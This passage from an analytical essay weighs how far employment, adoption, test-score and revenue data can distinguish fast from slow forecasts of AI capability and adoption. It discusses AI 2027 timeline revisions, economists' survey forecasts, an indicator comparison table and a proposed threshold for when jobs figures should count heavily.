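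At 75 percent of the original pace, the near-halt in programmer hiring would come in about April 2028 instead of July 2027. In a note included in Manuel's repost of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors call it plausible that the events of 2027 could happen up to about five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, those events would last until the end of 2031, so normal hiring in 2028 would be evidence against the timetable but not against the forecast as a whole.

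### Revisions that did not use jobs data

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has changed its dates several times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, shows that the authors' median dates for a superhuman programmer moved later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

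In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simple version of the method, the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

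The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers now, which is uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, and a survey of Anthropic employees that averaged 4. With the same doubling time, the automated coder would be 33 months away if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

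The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

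None of the methods in these updates uses unemployment or payroll figures. The forecasters moved their dates by years while national employment barely changed, which is reasonable given their view of how AI will develop. But their main evidence in November was a single estimate for one company, and its range was wide. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a date missed because of a pause would not count against them.

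### Where opposing forecasters agreed

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027* and others "AI as Normal Technology", published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a workshop that July and were surprised to find none. They agreed that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but that strong artificial general intelligence, which could do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. Until it did, industries would hand over tasks gradually, and people would still do most jobs in early 2029.

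Both sides expected people to be doing most jobs in early 2029, so steady employment until then would not favour either side. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, no matter how accurate the data were.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagreed with the *AI 2027* team about how much a high test score reveals about useful work. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI could solve the programming problems in a test better than any human and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thought the gap between tests and work was smaller, and their median dates for strong general intelligence ranged from 2030 to 2035. Tests on whole projects bear directly on this disagreement and can give results years before employment data does.

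The agreement has since weakened. Kokotajlo and Lifland signed the statement, but a year later they were among the forecasters who gave AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both also expect such AI to spread quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists. If strong general intelligence arrives in 2027, employment in 2029 would be a real test of that argument.

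### Economists' forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute helped to survey 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The researchers defined these scenarios by what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, and told respondents that adoption might lag behind. Under rapid progress, for example, AI would surpass all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

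In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave moderate AI progress a 47 percent chance and rapid progress 14 percent. But they expected economic growth and employment to stay close to existing trends, partly because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. Their forecast is close to the slow-adoption forecast.

Even in the rapid scenario, the forecasters expected fairly modest changes by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists their median forecasts as 3.3 percent growth in output, 2 percent growth in total factor productivity and 6 percent unemployment. The participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6 to about 59 percent.

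These forecasts imply that labour force participation would be a weak test of AI's abilities even in 2050. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports median forecasts of 59.2 percent after slow progress and 55.0 percent after rapid progress. The economists' 80 percent range for rapid progress runs from 45.5 to 61.0 percent, which includes the slow-progress median. If the rapid-progress forecast is roughly normally distributed and the slow-progress forecast is equally uncertain, participation of exactly 59.2 percent would be only about 1.3 times as likely under slow progress as under rapid progress. If the slow-progress range were half as wide, it would be about 2.5 times as likely.

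Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two economists could therefore watch the same AI pass the same tests in 2030 and still make very different employment forecasts.

Some forecasts include large changes in employment. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's 2025 suggestion that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Euronews (2026) describes a scenario by Citrini, a financial research firm, in which the United States enters a recession by mid-2027 and unemployment passes 10 percent by 2028. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so it would have to more than double within about two years. If it is still near 4 percent at the end of 2028, the Citrini scenario will have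 been wrong. But a recession with 10 percent unemployment would not prove that AI had caused it.

### The indicators compared

The table sets out what each kind of evidence would show under the fast, slow-adoption and slow-capability forecasts.

| Indicator | Delay behind capability | Fast forecast | Slow-adoption forecast | Slow-capability forecast | Main source of error | Who controls the data | What it separates |
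|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment records | Years, or months for hiring | Large losses in exposed jobs | Small losses | Very small losses | Other shocks and extra demand | Statistical agencies and payroll companies | Fast from the two slow forecasts |
| Task data | None, but ratings go out of date | AI can do most office tasks | AI can do most office tasks | AI can't do many key tasks | Raters judge short descriptions | Researchers and the US Department of Labor | Slow-capability from the other two |
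| Adoption surveys and usage records | Months to years | Depth rises quickly | Depth rises slowly | Use stalls at simple work | Unclear questions and missing users | Statistical agencies, researchers and AI companies | Fast from the two slow forecasts |
| Diffusion curves | Years | Steep rise to a high ceiling | Slow rise to a high ceiling | Early levelling off | Early data don't reveal the ceiling | Whoever runs the surveys | Fast from slow-adoption early, the two slow forecasts only late |
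| Direct tests | Days to months | Project scores keep rising | Project scores keep rising | Project scores level off low | Unusual tasks and unreliable grading | Test developers and AI companies | Slow-capability from the other two |
| Quick-adopting markets | Months | Demand for people falls there, then elsewhere | Demand for people falls mainly there | Demand falls only for simple work | Few markets, with their own ups and downs | Freelance platforms and software companies | Slow-adoption from slow-capability |
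| AI companies' revenue | Months | Rises quickly towards the level of wages | Keeps rising, but well behind capability | Stalls well below wages | Prices, computing shortages and a few big spenders | AI companies | Fast from the two slow forecasts |

No single indicator reliably separates all three forecasts, but direct tests and measurements of depth together could. Employment records separate the same forecasts as usage records, but later and with more interference from other causes. They are still essential for learning what happens to workers.

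Agreement between indicators is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Many employment studies sort occupations by the 2023 exposure ratings, so a wrong rating affects both the task data and the employment comparison. A few heavy users can also raise AI companies' revenue, token usage and average spending at the same time, so counting these as three separate confirmations of rapid uptake would lead to overconfidence.

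AI companies hold the best records of how much work people hand to AI, and they benefit if investors think their models are capable. Outsiders can test released models, but they usually need the developer's permission to test unreleased ones or to see customers' records. Payroll companies and statistical agencies have less reason to favour a particular result, although their data take longer to reflect changes in AI capability.

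### Reading the indicators together

In insurance claims handling, for example, researchers could measure how often AI completes a whole claim correctly, how much of the work it can do is delegated to it, and how the number of handlers changes. If AI performs well, staff delegate much of that work to it, and the number of handlers falls, automation is the obvious explanation. Other combinations are harder to interpret.

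If AI scores highly on tests and staff use it deeply, but the number of jobs stays the same, the most likely explanation is extra demand. If AI has taken over 40 percent of the work in a claims department of 100 people, 60 people can process the old number of claims, so all 100 should be able to process about two thirds more. If they do, AI is saving labour and the company is using that labour to do more. If they process no more claims than before, they may be spending the time saved on checking and correcting the AI's work, and the test scores probably overstate how useful it is.

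If an AI scores well but staff use it little, stable employment is weak evidence against its capability. If AI can complete 80 percent of claims but staff hand over only 3 percent of those, it does 2.4 percent of the work. If half of the labour saved becomes job losses, employment falls by 1.2 percent, which most existing studies would miss. High scores, little use and stable employment together support the slow-adoption forecast, and the next step is to find out why staff don't use the AI more.

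If scores are low, use is shallow and jobs are stable, only the low scores support the slow-capability forecast. The test is therefore worth repeating with better software and more time before anyone attributes the low scores to the model, since a better set-up contributed to the rise in scores on freelance projects.

If jobs disappear while AI scores poorly and people give it little work, something else is probably responsible. AI can't directly replace more labour than it saves, so the hours it saves are a rough upper limit on the job losses it directly causes. If AI saves 1 percent of an occupation's working hours and employment falls by 6 percent, at least 5 percentage points of the fall need another explanation. The cause could be high interest rates, or managers who cut staff because they expect AI to improve. Customers, such as those on freelance platforms, may also have stopped buying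 the service because they use AI themselves, so researchers need to count their use too.

The same limit applies to the missing jobs of young Americans. The 19 percent gap in exposed occupations comes to slightly less than 1 percent of all jobs in the payroll sample, while workers estimate that AI saves 2.1 percent of all working hours. If those estimates are about right, AI could have saved enough labour to account for the gap, though this doesn't show that it did. A gap of 5 percent of all jobs would have been too large for direct replacement to explain.

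For most office work, late 2026 looks like a case of low scores, shallow use and stable jobs, although project scores are rising quickly. Steady employment adds almost nothing to what the scores already show. Programming has higher scores, deeper use and a growing share of employment, which suggests that demand is absorbing much of the saved labour. But fewer young developers have jobs, so stable totals can hide losses for one group.

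### When employment data should count heavily

A reasonable rule is that an occupation's employment figures should count heavily in judging AI's capability only when two conditions are met. First, people have handed over to AI at least 20 percent of the work it can do in that occupation for a year. Second, the study can reliably detect a 4 percent change in the occupation's employment after allowing for other causes.

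These thresholds follow from the worked model. At a depth of 20 percent, an exposed occupation loses 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 percent, of its jobs under the slow-adoption forecast and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 percent, under the slow-capability forecast. To detect the 4-point difference reliably, a study needs a standard error of about 1.4 points. An estimate that exactly matches one forecast is then about 50 times as likely under that forecast as under the other.

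The evidence weakens sharply below this depth. At 10 percent, the predictions are only 2 points apart, and the same study would favour the matching forecast by less than 3 to 1. At 5 percent, the ratio would be about 1.3 to 1.

A year is long enough for a loss of this size to appear without layoffs. If a fifth of the workers leave each year, employers can shrink the occupation by 5 percent by not replacing a quarter of those who leave. In occupations where people rarely change jobs, researchers should wait longer.

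Researchers need to measure depth of use without assuming how capable AI is. They could test AI on a random sample of an occupation's tasks and count how many of the tasks it passes are ones that staff hand over to it. Counting all the work people give to AI would not be enough, because a capable AI used for few of the tasks it can do can handle as much work as a weak AI used for most of them.

The test would also measure AI's capability on the sampled tasks, so employment data would no longer be the main evidence of that capability. The data would instead show whether work that passes a test replaces paid labour.

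The rule can fail if extra demand reduces the share of saved labour that becomes job losses. If that share were a quarter instead of half, the two predictions would be 2 points apart at a depth of 20 percent. The depth would have to reach 40 percent for the same study to separate them as well as it could at 20 percent with a share of half.

None of the employment studies so far clearly meets both conditions. The Danish study is precise enough, but it covers chatbots up to the end of 2024 and didn't measure what share of the work they could do was delegated to them. The American payroll study reaches June 2026, but for workers over 35 it could miss an effect of about 8 points.

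A rough calculation shows when depth might be sufficient across the economy. If AI can do half of exposed work, the workers' estimate of time saved in August 2026 implies a depth of about 10 percent. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90 percent, depth would reach 20 percent in about two years if AI spread as fast as internet use did between its second and seventh years, or in about six years if it spread at the rate electric motors did in factories. Allowing another year for employment to respond, jobs figures would start to be strong evidence about AI capability in late 2029 in the first case and in 2033 in the second.

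Some occupations will reach the threshold much earlier than others. Berger expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, through a long series of transitions that start at different times and are sometimes rapid. If so, figures for a few occupations will become a good test while national averages remain a poor one. Programming is the obvious occupation to apply the rule to now, if researchers can measure depth there.

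The rule applies to using employment data to judge AI capability. The unemployment rate directly tests a forecast of 10 percent unemployment by 2028, so the rule isn't needed for that forecast.

### The missing measurements

The most useful new dataset would follow the same firms for several years and link the work they hand to AI with their payrolls and output. Researchers could then see whether a firm hires fewer people, and whether it produces more, after it hands more work to AI.

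The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a new set of indicators. The main one is a monthly dashboard of ADP payroll data from 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in November 2022. The lab compares employment in these occupations with records of how people use Claude. But the usage records describe whole occupations, so a firm that has never used AI counts the same as a heavy user if both employ the same kinds of workers.

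The lab also acknowledges that its exposure measures don't account for the extra demand that cheaper production can bring. It plans to try other measures, including the AI Jobs Transition Framework. A separate part of the project collects surveys of AI adoption by people and firms, but does not link the answers to the payroll records.

Another part, the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 signs that AI might be starting explosive economic growth. In May 2026, the lab found strong evidence in two, mild evidence in three and none in seven. One of the two is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. That share has been rising for a long time, so a further rise was likely with or without AI. Total factor productivity, which should speed up if AI is transforming the economy, showed no break from recent levels. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

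Humlum and Vestergaard's linked Danish data came closest to the ideal dataset. Repeating their survey every year and asking how much of each task people hand over would extend the data to AI agents. Surveys alone would miss agents that work without an employee, so the researchers would also need records from employers or AI companies.

The dataset would not have to be very large. Suppose firms' yearly employment growth typically differs from the average by 15 percentage points. Comparing 230 firms that use AI deeply with 230 that barely use it would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, as the rule requires. ADP's sample contains more than 50 times as many firms, so the harder problem is getting permission to combine payroll records with confidential records of AI use.

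Simply comparing firms that buy AI with firms that don't would be misleading if growing firms were more likely to buy it. Large employers could help researchers avoid this bias by introducing AI agents in randomly chosen offices first. Their payroll systems already record hiring and hours in each office, so researchers would mainly need to measure how much work the agents complete.

Forecasters are collecting another kind of evidence. The economists' survey contains exact predictions for 2030 that anyone can later score, and the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gathers predictions about AI capabilities. The joint statement also announced work on measures that would show early whether the world was heading for *AI 2027* or for AI as a normal technology.
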